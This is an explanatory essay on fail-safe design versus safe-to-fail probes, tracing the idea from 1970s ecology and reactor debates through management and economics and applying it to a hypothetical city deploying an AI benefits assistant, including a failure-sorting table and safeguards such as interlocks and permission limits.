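# Safe-to-fail probes and fail-safe guarantees in deploying AI into complex social systems

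## What fail-safe and safe-to-fail mean, and where the distinction came from

Fail-safe and safe-to-fail are two ways of preparing for failure in something people depend on, such as a dam, a fishery or a public service. A fail-safe design prevents specified failures or makes them end in a harmless state. A safe-to-fail arrangement assumes that some failures will happen anyway, and keeps them small, survivable and informative. Engineers and ecologists drew the contrast in the 1970s, in an argument about nuclear reactors and insect pests. It has since spread to management and city planning, and it matters to anyone who deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system where people will react to it.

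A city that makes 40,000 benefit decisions a month might want an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions, draft decisions and flag suspicious claims. Under a fail-safe approach, the city would list the failures it fears and engineer against each. For example, it might give the software no power to stop payments, so that a false flag could at worst send a file to a caseworker. Under a safe-to-fail approach, the city would accept that its list has gaps. Caseworkers may stop reading the drafts once they trust them. Claimants may share tips on wording that avoids a flag, and honest people who never hear the tips may then draw more of the suspicion. Nobody can predict how far any of this will go, so the city would let the assistant draft a few hundred decisions in one district, keep enough staff to redo them all, and watch what happens. This is a probe, a small experiment that the city can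 recover from and that it runs to learn how people respond rather than to prove that the plan works.

### The origin of the terms

The pairing of the two terms comes from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria. Jones, Holling and Peterman (1975), in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, credited it to W.C. Clark, who coined it at a 1974 meeting on the institute's energy research. They described a fail-safe policy as an attempt to make sure that nothing goes wrong. Its designers build for any eventuality and make failure so unlikely that managers often behave as if it were impossible. The designers of a safe-fail policy (an older term for safe-to-fail) accept that failure will happen and try to reduce the harm it causes.

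The first of these definitions is a little unfair to engineers. A railway signal that turns red when its wire breaks is fail-safe in the ordinary engineering sense, and its designer plainly expected the wire to break one day. A workable definition therefore has to cover both preventing failure and making it harmless, and both require someone to specify the failure in advance.

In *Hypotheticality, Resilience and Option Foreclosure* (Clark and Swain, 1975), the notes of a workshop at the institute that July, Clark sorted the unknown by how much a planner can specify. Under "risk", the planner knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under "uncertainty", the planner knows the outcomes but not their probabilities. Under "surprise", the planner cannot even list the outcomes. Clark compared surprise to the error term in a statistical analysis, which holds whatever the analyst could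 not, or could not be bothered to, account for. A fail-safe design can deal with risk and a good deal of uncertainty, but it can do little about surprise, which falls outside its specification.

The engineers at the workshop had met the same difficulty with reactors. Häfele (1973), in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, noted that engineers normally learn by building a machine, seeing how it breaks and building a better one. Nobody can learn reactor safety that way, because the consequences of an error reach too far. Reactor engineers therefore test the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods separately and reason from the parts to the whole. But that reasoning rests on assumptions about how the parts interact, and a test large enough to include the interactions shows only that one device worked in one place on one day.

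Häfele argued that engineers can make the probability of an accident as small as they like by adding safeguards, but can never reduce it to zero. Some risk remains because nobody can completely measure the particular circumstances of each case, not because the physics is unknown. People cannot settle arguments about this residual risk by experience, because nobody dares to gather that experience. Häfele called this condition "hypotheticality".

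Häfele himself proposed two ways of living with this problem. The first was "embedding", which means judging a risk against those people already live with. For example, he compared the limit of 5 millirem of radiation a year from a power plant with the 120 or so that people receive from nature. The second was formal debate. In a licensing procedure with deadlines, designers have to answer their opponents' arguments round after round, and Häfele hoped this exchange could partly replace the trials that nobody could run.

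Jones and colleagues wanted a way out of hypotheticality. They wrote that industrial society had grown because failures served as "an essential probe into the unknown", and that the success of fail-safe engineering had led to systems too large for anyone to learn from their failures. One of the three, the ecologist C.S. Holling, told the workshop that he wanted designs that would make hypotheticality irrelevant by making trial and error safe again.

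Holling took his model from ecosystems, which persist through fires, droughts and pest outbreaks. He later distinguished two kinds of resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996). Engineering resilience is a system's resistance to disturbance near its normal state and the speed of its return to that state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. A benefits office that clears its backlog two days after a computer failure has high engineering resilience. Whether it could still decide claims after losing the software for three months depends on its ecological resilience, which can't be inferred from its quick recovery.

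The 1975 paper also had a social example, taken from the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's work in New Guinea. The villagers he studied ate pigs only at special ceremonies. As the herd grew, the pigs got into the gardens and neighbours quarrelled. When the quarrelling reached a critical point, the village held a feast and ate the pigs. This is far from optimal as food production, but Jones and colleagues interpreted it as a way of producing frequent failures that people can detect and control, which prevents a worse one. They suggested such "mini-disasters" only for the poorly understood parts of a system, with ordinary fail-safe design for the parts that people know well and can monitor.

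### A model of the trade-off

At the workshop, Harry Swain drew a chart with the damage a failure would do on one axis and its probability on the other. The realistic choices ranged from policies that fail often but do little damage to policies that fail rarely but ruinously. Jones and colleagues formalised the chart with some algebra, in response to the cyberneticist Stafford Beer and the mathematician John Casti, who had advised large organisations to widen the range of pressures they can tolerate without collapsing.

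The model has two main quantities. Call the performance of a system *x*; in the benefits office it might be the share of claims that staff decide correctly and on time. Call the pressure on it *b*, say the number of hard cases per caseworker, above or below the usual level. While *b* is moderate, *x* can stay high. When *b* passes a threshold the high level ceases to be possible, and *x* drops suddenly to a low one. The simplest equation that behaves like this is

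*x*³ + *ax* + *b* = 0,

where *a* is a negative number that sets the scale. Plotted against *b*, the solutions form a curve that folds back on itself, and the edge of the upper part is the cliff.

At that edge the curve is vertical, which means that 3*x*² + *a* = 0. Write *h* for the value of *x* there, so that *a* = −3*h*². Putting this back into the equation gives the pressure at which collapse happens, the width of the fold:

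*w* = 2*h*³.

The lower part of the curve lies at −2*h* at the same pressure, so the total fall is 3*h*. If *h* is 1, the system tolerates a pressure of 2 and then falls by 3. Doubling *h* to 2 doubles the fall to 6 and raises the tolerated pressure eightfold, to 16.

Easing the pressure to just below the threshold does not undo a collapse, because the low level is also stable there. Performance recovers by itself only when *b* drops below −*w*, which means falling from 2 to −2 in the narrow system and from 16 to −16 in the wide one.

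The paper then defines liability as the cost of a collapse times its probability, *L* = *C* × *P*. The cost grows with the fall, and the probability is the chance that the pressure exceeds *w*. With no fall there is no liability, so *L* starts from zero and at first rises as the fold grows. After that, *L* keeps rising only if the cost grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the probability tends to shrink quickly because *w* = 2*h*³. If the chance of a pressure greater than *w* is proportional to 1/*w*, which allows for many extreme events, doubling *h* cuts the probability to an eighth. Liability then goes up only if the cost grows more than eightfold when the fall doubles. If the pressures follow a bell curve, hardly any cost could grow fast enough to keep liability rising for long.

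Jones and colleagues conceded that Beer and Casti had a good case on expected loss alone, and that only an extremely steep cost function would overturn it. They still declined to make minimizing *L* the goal. They said little more than that it would serve both survivors and victims badly, but the worry is easy to reconstruct. A one-in-a-million chance of ruining a million households has the same expected loss as the certain ruin of one household, but a city that has to go on governing afterwards has reason to treat them differently. Jones and colleagues also complained that engineers tend to work on the probability and leave the cost to somebody else.

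Their other conclusion was that postponing a disaster may make it worse when it comes. Their example was the spruce budworm, an insect that strips fir trees in eastern Canada. New Brunswick had controlled it for more than 25 years, and the managers knew that if control lapsed, the outbreak would be much worse than the one they had started with. Two decades later, Holling described what had happened since. Spraying had saved the pulp mills in the short term, which encouraged the industry to build more of them, while moderate damage spread through an increasingly uniform forest. In the late 1970s an inventory found too little wood to supply the existing mills, and a new law reorganised forest management. This supports the claim about growing dependence better than the claim about a final catastrophe, because the result was a timber shortage, to which past harvests had also contributed, and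 the province adapted to it.

In the budworm story, the threshold can also move closer by itself. The model explicitly excludes such systems and keeps the threshold fixed until somebody moves it, but most of Holling's later cases are of the excluded kind. On African grasslands, herds of wild animals used to graze hard and move on, which gave tough, deep-rooted grasses a chance to grow. Ranchers replaced this with steady, moderate grazing. The land became more productive, but the drought-resistant grasses dwindled, and a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the pasture into scrub. The benefits office's margin of safety could shrink in the same way, without any large failure, if its caseworkers spent three years approving drafts and forgot how to decide a hard claim unaided.

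Tight control does not always end this way, and Holling himself gave a counterexample. Mammals thrive while keeping their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. They use five overlapping mechanisms, none of them very efficient, and they continue to explore their surroundings. It is unclear how far this applies to institutions, but it suggests that a safe-to-fail approach can include control.

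Jones and colleagues warned that the trade-off curves of their simple fold model need not match those of a real system, so the factor of eight is not a reliable estimate for a benefits office. The direction of the trade-off is more believable than its size. The calculation also depends on how often extreme pressures occur, which a city knows very little about when it introduces a new technology.

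Clark and Swain record a blunter complaint from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who was at the workshop. He lost patience with ecologists for rediscovering what every business student learns, which is to diversify when in doubt. He had a point about much of the practical advice. Someone replied that decision theorists can put a price on surprise by asking what a person would pay to be rid of it, but that engineers can't work out from that price how to design for surprise.

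The 1975 paper goes beyond diversification by considering the value of information. A collapse reveals where the threshold was, so a manager can spend money in the right place next time. But the paper adds that this knowledge is of little use if nobody can restore the system. Clark's notes include the same caveat, that deliberately crossing a boundary to keep track of where it is makes sense only if one can cross back.

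### How the idea reached management

A manager who combines fail-safe design for the known parts with small failures for the rest has to tell the parts apart, which is roughly what the Cynefin framework is for. Dave Snowden began it at IBM in 1999 and gave it a Welsh name, pronounced kuh-NEV-in, that means something like "habitat". *The new dynamics of strategy* (Kurtz and Snowden, 2003) described it at length, and *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) brought it to readers of the *Harvard Business Review*. The framework sorts problems by how cause and effect are related. Its labels have changed over the years (the "clear" domain was first "known" and then "simple"), and the last column below applies them to the invented city.

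| Domain | Cause and effect | What the manager does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Anyone can see the link | Sense, categorise, respond | Reading a payment off a fixed table of rates |
| Complicated | Experts can find the link | Sense, analyse, respond | Checking whether drafted decisions follow benefit law |
| Complex | The link makes sense only afterwards | Probe, sense, respond | How claimants and caseworkers change their habits around the assistant |
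| Chaotic | Nobody can find a link in time to use it | Act, sense, respond | Thousands of wrong letters go out overnight |

Clear and complicated problems are "ordered", meaning that a right answer exists and somebody can find it with enough effort. A fifth domain, disorder, covers situations where people cannot agree on which of the other four they are in. Kurtz and Snowden noticed that each person then pulls the problem towards the domain where they feel most powerful, so experts call for more research and rule-makers call for more rules.

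Snowden and Boone compare a complicated system to a Ferrari and a complex one to a rainforest. An expert mechanic can take the car apart and put it back together unchanged, but the forest is always in flux, and a change in one place sets off unplanned changes elsewhere. In a complex system, a manager cannot analyse the situation before acting. Snowden and Boone recommend experiments that are "safe to fail", and warn against the temptation to demand "fail-safe business plans with defined outcomes".

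People are harder to predict than forests. Kurtz and Snowden give several reasons why models that work for ant colonies fail for human organisations. A person moves between several identities. A caseworker, for example, may act as a city employee in the morning and as a claimant's neighbour in the afternoon. People can also make new rules or break old ones on purpose, and they respond to news from far outside their surroundings. A complex social system consists of people and institutions who adapt to an intervention and to one another, so nobody can reliably predict the intervention's effects. The benefits office is such a system even if its software is ordinary engineering.

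Watching a complex system therefore also affects it. Kurtz and Snowden write that "every intervention is also a diagnostic", and the reverse is true as well. Caseworkers who know that the city is counting how often they correct the assistant may start to correct it more. Once an outcome has settled, it looks logical, but many other outcomes would have looked just as logical, so a city that writes a procedure in response to last year's surprise may be well prepared for something that will not happen again.

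None of this makes the whole office complex. Kurtz and Snowden complain about business books that treat everything as complex, and insist that any real organisation mixes order and its opposite. Finding out what the rate table contains, for example, doesn't require an experiment. The framework's inventors say it affects how people make decisions, but acknowledge that they can claim much less logical or empirical proof for it. If the city's lawyers think drafting decisions is complicated and its caseworkers think it is complex, Cynefin gives them words for the disagreement but no measurement that would settle it.

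### A system that survives, or an experiment that may fail

The phrase acquired a second meaning as it moved from Laxenburg to the business press. Clark and his colleagues used "safe-fail" to describe a system that can survive a failure, such as a forest or a village with too many pigs. Snowden uses it mainly to describe an experiment. His firm, the Cynefin Company, describes the change as a switch from fail-safe design to "safe-fail experimentation", and in *Safe-to-fail Probes*, Snowden (2010) uses the term for small, contained trials that approach a problem in different ways.

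A system can be safe-to-fail in the older sense without being so in the newer one. If our city kept its paper forms, a well-staffed appeals team and caseworkers who can still do the job by hand, it would survive a bad failure of the assistant without ever having run an experiment, though it might learn about the trouble only when it came. If the city instead ran a trial on 200 claims after dismissing the people who could have corrected the mistakes, the trial would be small but still unsafe for those claimants. An experiment's safety depends on the system around it, so the older sense has to hold, at least locally, before the newer one can.

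City planners mostly use the older sense. Ahern (2011), in *From fail-safe to safe-to-fail*, introduced the term to city planning in response to plans that tried to keep cities stable. Ahern proposed strategies such as redundancy, diversity and modular design, as well as adaptive planning, which is closer to Snowden's experiments. Kim, Carvalhaes and colleagues, in *Leveraging SETS Resilience Capabilities for Safe-to-Fail Infrastructure and Climate Change*, give the example of a crowded city that builds homes near a flood plain beside green buffers that may overflow, and adds flood warnings and insurance.

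Kim and colleagues also raise a difficulty that is hard to see in the 1975 algebra, which treats the cost of failure as a single quantity. Planning for a failure means deciding whom it will affect, and people differ in how well they can cope. When something breaks under a fail-safe plan, officials can point to the design manual. Under a safe-to-fail plan, they have chosen in advance where the failure will fall, and Kim and colleagues find it unclear how much responsibility officials then bear. They add that if the choice leaves out the people least able to respond, the planned failure may make them more vulnerable. This is a particular problem for a benefits office, where many of the people in any probe will have little to fall back on if a payment goes wrong.

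## Deciding which failures can be allowed to happen

A single deployment can fail in several ways, so officials have to decide separately which failures to allow. The benefits assistant might send a claimant a badly worded letter, or it might expose the bank details of everyone in the city's records. Labeling the whole project "high-risk" may delay better letters for years because of a danger that has little to do with them, while labeling it all "experimental" may lead the city to treat a data leak as a chance to learn.

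### Six questions about each failure

The sorting starts with a list. Caseworkers, claimants, lawyers and engineers write down the ways in which the assistant could go wrong, one to a line, and then ask the same questions about every line:

1. Is there a limit to the worst loss? A confusing letter costs a phone call, but a wrongful refusal can cost a family its home.
2. Can the city contain the failure? Bad drafts in one district stay in that district. Leaked data can go anywhere.
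3. How soon would anyone notice? People complain about a rude letter within days. Someone whom the assistant wrongly discouraged from applying may never find out.
4. Can the city undo the harm for the person who suffered it? Back pay replaces the money but not the home.
5. Could one cause produce many failures at once? Two hundred tired caseworkers make two hundred different mistakes, while one faulty model can make the same mistake in two hundred files.
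6. Can anyone specify the failure well enough to engineer against it? "The software stops a payment without a caseworker's approval" is precise. "Claimants lose trust in the office" isn't.

If a failure is small, contained, quickly visible and reversible, the city can let it happen inside a probe and learn from it. Otherwise, if engineers can specify the failure, they should build a guarantee against it. If they can't, the city has to either leave out that part of the deployment or change it until the failure is safe to allow or can be specified, for example by removing a function or keeping a person in charge of it.

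Most failures get mixed answers to these questions, and adding the answers into a score would be a mistake. For example, a fault that reaches all 40,000 people at once is tolerable if it is a misplaced comma. The questions come from arguments that political scientists, economists and probabilists have had since the 1970s, and the objections to those arguments affect how a city should use the questions.

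### Learning from errors, and learning too late

The case for allowing any failures owes a lot to the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose 1988 book *Searching for Safety* compared two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, which he described as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience means learning from error how to bounce back in better shape. The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts that the book opens by presenting the same choice as one between trial and error and "trial without error". Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

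Wildavsky (1979) had already defended this view in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written on 1 April 1979, a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He asked whether the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it did not, because mistakes and accidents only show that risk is part of life.

The thesis applies easily to the benefits office. Suppose the assistant would cut the wait for a decision from six weeks to four. If the city spends another year imagining dangers, every new claimant that year will go without money for two weeks longer than necessary, and some will fall behind on the rent. No incident report will include them, because the software didn't fail. To sort failures fairly, the city has to count these people and compare the assistant's errors with those that caseworkers already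 make.

Resilience depends on who has to recover. A society can rebuild a collapsed bridge, so in a sense it is resilient to the collapse, but the people who were on the bridge are not. Likewise, a city could recover from 200 wrongful refusals within a week by apologising and correcting the records, while some of the 200 households were still looking for somewhere to live. The fourth question is therefore about the person harmed, not the office. If the answer is bad for that person, the office's resilience does not make up for it.

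Learning from error also requires people to notice the error while they can still act on it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this problem, which others named the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended careful trial and error, with decentralised decisions, flexible designs and steps small enough to learn from along the way.

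The dilemma is only a tendency. Some effects can be foreseen before deployment, such as the harm caused by leaked bank details. Entrenchment is also partly a choice. A city can more easily reverse its decision if it keeps its records in a format other software can read and signs a one-year contract instead of a ten-year one, though flexible arrangements usually cost more.

A city can also become entrenched without anyone choosing it. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled a population of workers who do a task either unaided or with AI. The value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, while AI-assisted work has a fixed value whatever the worker's skill. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI, and workers tend to copy colleagues who get better results.

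In this model, experts take up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work, whose value is set at 1. Going back is much harder, because a worker who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, gets poor results for a while and is tempted to return to AI before relearning the job. With Lambiotte's default settings, the population returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. Doubling the speed at which people relearn raises that threshold to 0.49, while the speed at which they forget has no effect on it. Between the two thresholds the population stays in whichever state it is already in, much as performance did in the fold model of 1975. A temporary advantage is therefore enough to lock people in, such as the period of low prices that Lambiotte gives as an example.

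Workers in Lambiotte's model follow each other, whereas a city can order its caseworkers to decide some claims unaided. The model is also theoretical, though Lambiotte cites a report that experienced endoscopists lost skill after routine AI assistance. Still, it gives a reason to assess reversibility separately for the software and the staff. It also suggests that an average test score would be a poor guide to reversibility for the staff. Two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the remaining expertise belongs to the people who still work unaided.

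### What it is worth to wait

Economists can estimate the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop but never restore. If people may later learn how valuable the wilderness was, leaving it alone today has an extra value, called quasi-option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

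Suppose the city wants to dismiss its appeals team once the assistant is running. This would save 10 million if the assistant turns out well and lose 6 million if it turns out badly, and the city thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Dismissing the team now has an expected gain of 2 million (half of 10 minus half of 6). If the city instead waits a year, learns which case it is in and dismisses the team only in the good one, the expected gain is 5 million. Keeping the option open is worth the difference, 3 million, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than that.

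This calculation has two weaknesses. First, the effects of delay can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that a policy's costs may be as impossible to recover as the benefits it protects, and claimants cannot get back a winter they spent without money. Second, the city might learn nothing by waiting. Fisher himself, with Michael Hanemann, pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that the original result assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the city can find out how claimants respond to the assistant only by letting them use it, it could know no more after a year of waiting.

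The economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues against delay in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, using a model with two periods. In each period, AI brings a benefit proportional to how widely people use it, and if it is harmful, it also does damage that exceeds the benefit. The planner doesn't know at the start whether AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the scale of use, so full use is certain to reveal the harm, while without any use the planner learns nothing.

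Let the benefit of full use be 1 per period and the damage 3, and let the second period count for 0.9 of the first. If the planner could learn nothing, AI would be worth adopting only if the chance of harm were below one in three. If the planner can withdraw it after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 49%, because one bad period buys the knowledge needed for the next. If the planner can't withdraw it, starting at full scale makes sense only below about 21%, and at a chance of one in three the best start is half scale. (These figures follow from the model's payoffs. The threshold that the 2024 draft prints for the reversible case has a sign the wrong way round and comes out much too high.)

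Reversibility therefore more than doubles the risk worth taking at full scale, which is a strong argument for finding out early whether a system can be reversed. The assumption about learning is harder to accept in general, because it implies that a trial on 1% of cases would detect a real harm only one time in a hundred. That may be about right for effects that appear only when everybody uses the system, such as tips about wording spreading through a whole city. It is much too pessimistic about mistakes in individual drafts, since a few hundred files would reveal a common one. Gans also seems to see some value in small trials, and an opinion piece he published the same year, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

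In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) found that adoption should be gradual in a model where society learns about the risks as time passes. Gans calls this "lab learning", and most of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how the information arrives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from the passage of time and from use. In their model, a firm decides how fast to expand a technology that nobody can scale back, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on each period's growth that changes as evidence comes in. They note that a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology.

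For the third question, the city should therefore ask both how soon it would notice a failure and whether more testing, more time or more users would reveal it. A vendor's claim that the city can learn only from full deployment may be true of just one failure on the list. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, gives another reason for caution. What a firm learns from full production can apply only to a brittle system that it will soon replace, whereas a pilot that maps the work and builds reusable tests produces knowledge that remains useful when the software changes.

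### Small chances of ruin, many times over

Some losses leave nobody able to learn from them. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this ruin, and their simplest example is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. Even a tiny chance of ruin makes ruin almost certain if it is accepted enough times. If a tiny chance of ruin seems reasonable once, there will be equally good reasons to accept it the next time.

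If each probe carries a chance *p* of ruin, and the probes are independent of each other, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* probes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a thousand probes that each carry a 0.1% chance, that is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a hundred such probes, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.5%. To keep that chance below 1% for a thousand probes, each one could have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, which no city could confirm by running trials. These figures assume that the probes fail independently. If all thousand used the same model and would fail for the same reason, the chance of any failure could be as low as 0.1%, but they would then all fail together.

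Taleb and colleagues restrict the argument to harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. For local harm they recommend ordinary risk management. They think small amounts of nuclear power can be managed this way because its dangers are well studied and fairly local, but they would forbid genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and interbreed irreversibly. Wolf Häfele, however, had used reactors as his example of a technology too dangerous to learn from by trial and error, so experts who agree that some failures are unacceptable can still disagree about which ones.

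Few of a benefits assistant's actions could ruin a society, and most of its failures are local by the standards of Taleb and colleagues, who leave individuals to take risks according to their own preferences. But a claimant in a probe has usually not chosen the risk, and an eviction may be close to ruin for that person. If one decision in a thousand caused a household to lose its home, about 40 households would lose their homes each month in a city that makes 40,000 decisions a month, with little effect on the city's finances.

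A more basic objection is that refusing to act may also carry a slight chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as effectively infinite, so that no finite benefit can outweigh even a slight chance of it. If both acting and refusing to act carry that chance, comparing their harms can't show which to choose. Taleb and colleagues do have a good reply to the charge that their principle would keep everyone at home. A pedestrian's death does not spread to other pedestrians, who may even learn from it, and in general "local failure serves as information for improvement".

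Their reply about hunger is weaker. Supporters of golden rice, which is modified to supply a precursor of vitamin A, say that it would help malnourished people now. Taleb and colleagues answer that vitamin fortification and better policies against poverty can do this without the unknown risks. That answer works only if somebody provides these alternatives; otherwise, rejecting the rice leaves people without the vitamin they need. By the same reasoning, a city that rejects the assistant because it could hire more caseworkers should hire them.

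### Acting on incomplete evidence

Most of these arguments assume that someone can wait for better evidence. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, doubt that AI regulators can. They treat AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems, in which small changes can set off cascades and rare events can cause most of the damage. They make proposals about the timing and structure of regulation and the level of risk that should trigger it.

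Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators need the means to act early and on a large scale. The case for intervention can weaken even as evidence accumulates. For example, closing borders is most useful at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least, and achieves little once the disease is everywhere. Action must also reach every place where people use a system, so they think automated oversight may become necessary, despite its risks, where manual checks cannot keep up.

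They want rules that regulators revise as information comes in. They find that the main frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, already allow for revision but don't specify what information should prompt it. They consider this tolerable, perhaps even preferable, because no rule can foresee every contingency. Regulators may well need that freedom, but a city running its own probe is safer if its officials write down in advance what would make them stop, because officials who have announced a project can usually find a reason to continue it.

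Their proposal on thresholds is the most useful for sorting failures. They argue that regulators should sometimes act on partial evidence, for example by tightening a safety standard after the interim results of a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. When harm spreads, they reason, the damage from delay multiplies, while the burden of acting early often just adds up. If the number of wrong decisions doubled every week, five weeks of delay would multiply it by 32, while five weeks of extra checks would cost five times as much as one week. In such a case, precaution passes the cost-benefit test that critics usually say it fails.

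All of this depends on the harm spreading. Wrong advice might spread if claimants pass it on to each other, but a clumsy sentence does not. The harm done by intervening early may also grow faster than Kolt and colleagues allow, because a household that waits longer for money can fall into debts that lead to more debt. They leave the thresholds for particular settings to future work, and say that a central consideration is how connected the systems are.

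Connection also matters to the fifth question. Many products now run on a few foundation models, large general-purpose models that firms adapt to different uses, and Kolt and colleagues warn that failures may be correlated as a result. If a dozen cities buy assistants built on the same model, a defect could produce the same wrongful refusals in all of them in the same week. Each city might judge that it had contained its own failure, but the charities and courts that help people with appeals would face a surge in demand from all twelve cities at once.

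### Would two people sort the list in the same way?

The Cynefin framework also sorts problems before anyone acts on them, and its critics say that its categories are subjective and little tested. They have called terms such as "known" and "sense" ambiguous and asked for a more rigorous foundation. In 2024, 25 years after he started work on the categories, Snowden conceded that he may have been overconfident in thinking that people understood what "chaos" meant. That is a fairly serious admission, because chaos is one of only a few categories in the framework.

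The criticism seems largely right if Cynefin is meant to classify problems reliably. Different people would usually have to classify the same problem the same way, and the classification would have to predict which way of acting works better. Cynefin's inventors never claimed to have proved either.

The six questions also require judgement, but officials can check some of the answers. They can count how many people a faulty template would reach, plant a few errors in test files to see how long staff take to notice them, and switch the assistant off for a day to see whether the office copes. To test the whole procedure cheaply, the city could have caseworkers, lawyers and claimants sort the same list of failures separately, then compare the results. If they disagree about a failure, the city doesn't yet understand it and should probably treat it as the most worried group does until it knows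 more.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) raises an objection that applies to any such list. In a complex system, harm is often delayed, moves from one place to another, and comes from interactions that nobody would have written down. Classifying risks also changes behavior, because firms start to design products to fit the convenient category. A vendor that has to meet strict conditions for "fraud flags" might offer the city "priority hints" that do the same job. Forbidding the software to stop payments could also move harm, if overworked caseworkers began to suspend every flagged claim as a precaution.

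Paz argues from the general properties of complex systems, and would replace fixed categories with maps of how people and institutions affect one another. The city could draw such a map, but it would still have to decide which functions to switch on. More modestly, it could treat the sorting as provisional and repeat it after each probe, adding any surprises as new entries.

### The benefits assistant's failures, sorted

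The table below sorts six failures of the benefits assistant by whether they can be allowed to happen. The answers are for an imaginary city with a working appeals process, and a city without one would have to change several of them.

| Failure | Worst loss | Can the city contain it? | When would anyone notice? | Can the city undo it? | Many at once? | Can engineers specify it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
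| Clumsy wording | Confusion, extra phone calls | Yes, by limiting the number of letters | Within days | Yes, with a second letter | Yes, but each harm is small | Poorly, since readers differ | Allow it in a probe |
| Wrong advice | Months of lost income | Partly, since people repeat advice | Weeks later, or never | Yes, if the city backdates claims | Yes | Partly: dates and amounts, but not every question | Guarantee dates and amounts; probe the rest and promise to backdate |
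| Wrongful refusal | Debt or eviction | Yes, if a caseworker makes every decision | On appeal, if the claimant appeals | The money, but not a lost home | Yes | Yes, as an action the software may not take | Guarantee that software never refuses a claim; probe the drafts |
| Biased fraud flags | Repeated investigations of the same groups | Partly | After months, by comparing groups | Partly | Yes | Partly: known groups, but not unexpected ones | First compare flags with outcomes, without acting on them |
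| Data leak | Lasting exposure to fraud or violence | No | Perhaps never | No | Yes, every record | Mostly | Guarantee; never use it as a lesson |
| Loss of staff skill | An office that can't correct its software | Yes, by district | After months or years | Slowly | Yes, across the staff | Partly | Keep some work unaided; probe slowly |

Wrong advice is harder to detect and correct than a wrong refusal, though it looks less harmful. A claimant who is refused gets a letter explaining how to appeal. When the assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify and they give up, there is no decision or file, and nobody complains. The city would have to find these people itself, for example by checking a sample of conversations against the rules and contacting everyone who received a wrong answer.

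A change in design can change which failures are allowable, as it did with refusals. If the software could refuse claims by itself, hardly any size of probe would be acceptable, because some of the people in it could lose their homes before an appeal was heard. Now that a caseworker has to make each decision, the same error in a draft wastes only a few minutes, provided that the caseworker really reads it. The city can therefore allow most of these errors and learn from them.

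The loss of staff skill affects the answers in the other rows. If a probe runs so long that caseworkers can no longer recognise and correct a wrongful refusal, failures that were safe to allow at the start become unsafe, even though the software has not changed.

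## Guaranteeing that certain failures do no harm

The benefits assistant must not be able to stop a payment by itself. Engineers can state this failure exactly, so they can start guarding against it before anyone knows whether the assistant gives good advice. They name the hazard, choose a safe state, find a mechanism that puts the system in that state even when the assistant misbehaves, and test the mechanism. They then write down why they trust the mechanism so that an outsider can check their reasoning.

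### From a hazard to a safety case

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances outside the system are bad enough. Here the loss is a household being unable to pay its rent, and the hazard is a payment that has stopped without a caseworker's decision. Some households could live on savings for a month, but the city doesn't control who has savings. Its engineers therefore assume the household has none and concentrate on preventing the hazard.

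The safe state is the condition that the system falls into when something goes wrong. For people who already receive money, the obvious choice is to keep paying the last approved amount until a caseworker decides otherwise. But if a claimant's circumstances have changed, the city will overpay, and a demand for the money six months later may hurt as much as a missed payment. The safe state therefore needs a rule that the city won't reclaim what it overpaid through its own delay. New applicants have no approved amount, so keeping payments unchanged would leave them with nothing. They would need a more active safe state, such as an emergency payment that goes out after 14 days without a decision.

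Engineers have several mechanisms for reaching a safe state. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. In the benefits office, the payment system could accept a stop order only with a caseworker's login and a written reason. A permission limit would let the assistant's account read files and save drafts, but not change payments. A default to a human would send any case the software can't finish to a caseworker.

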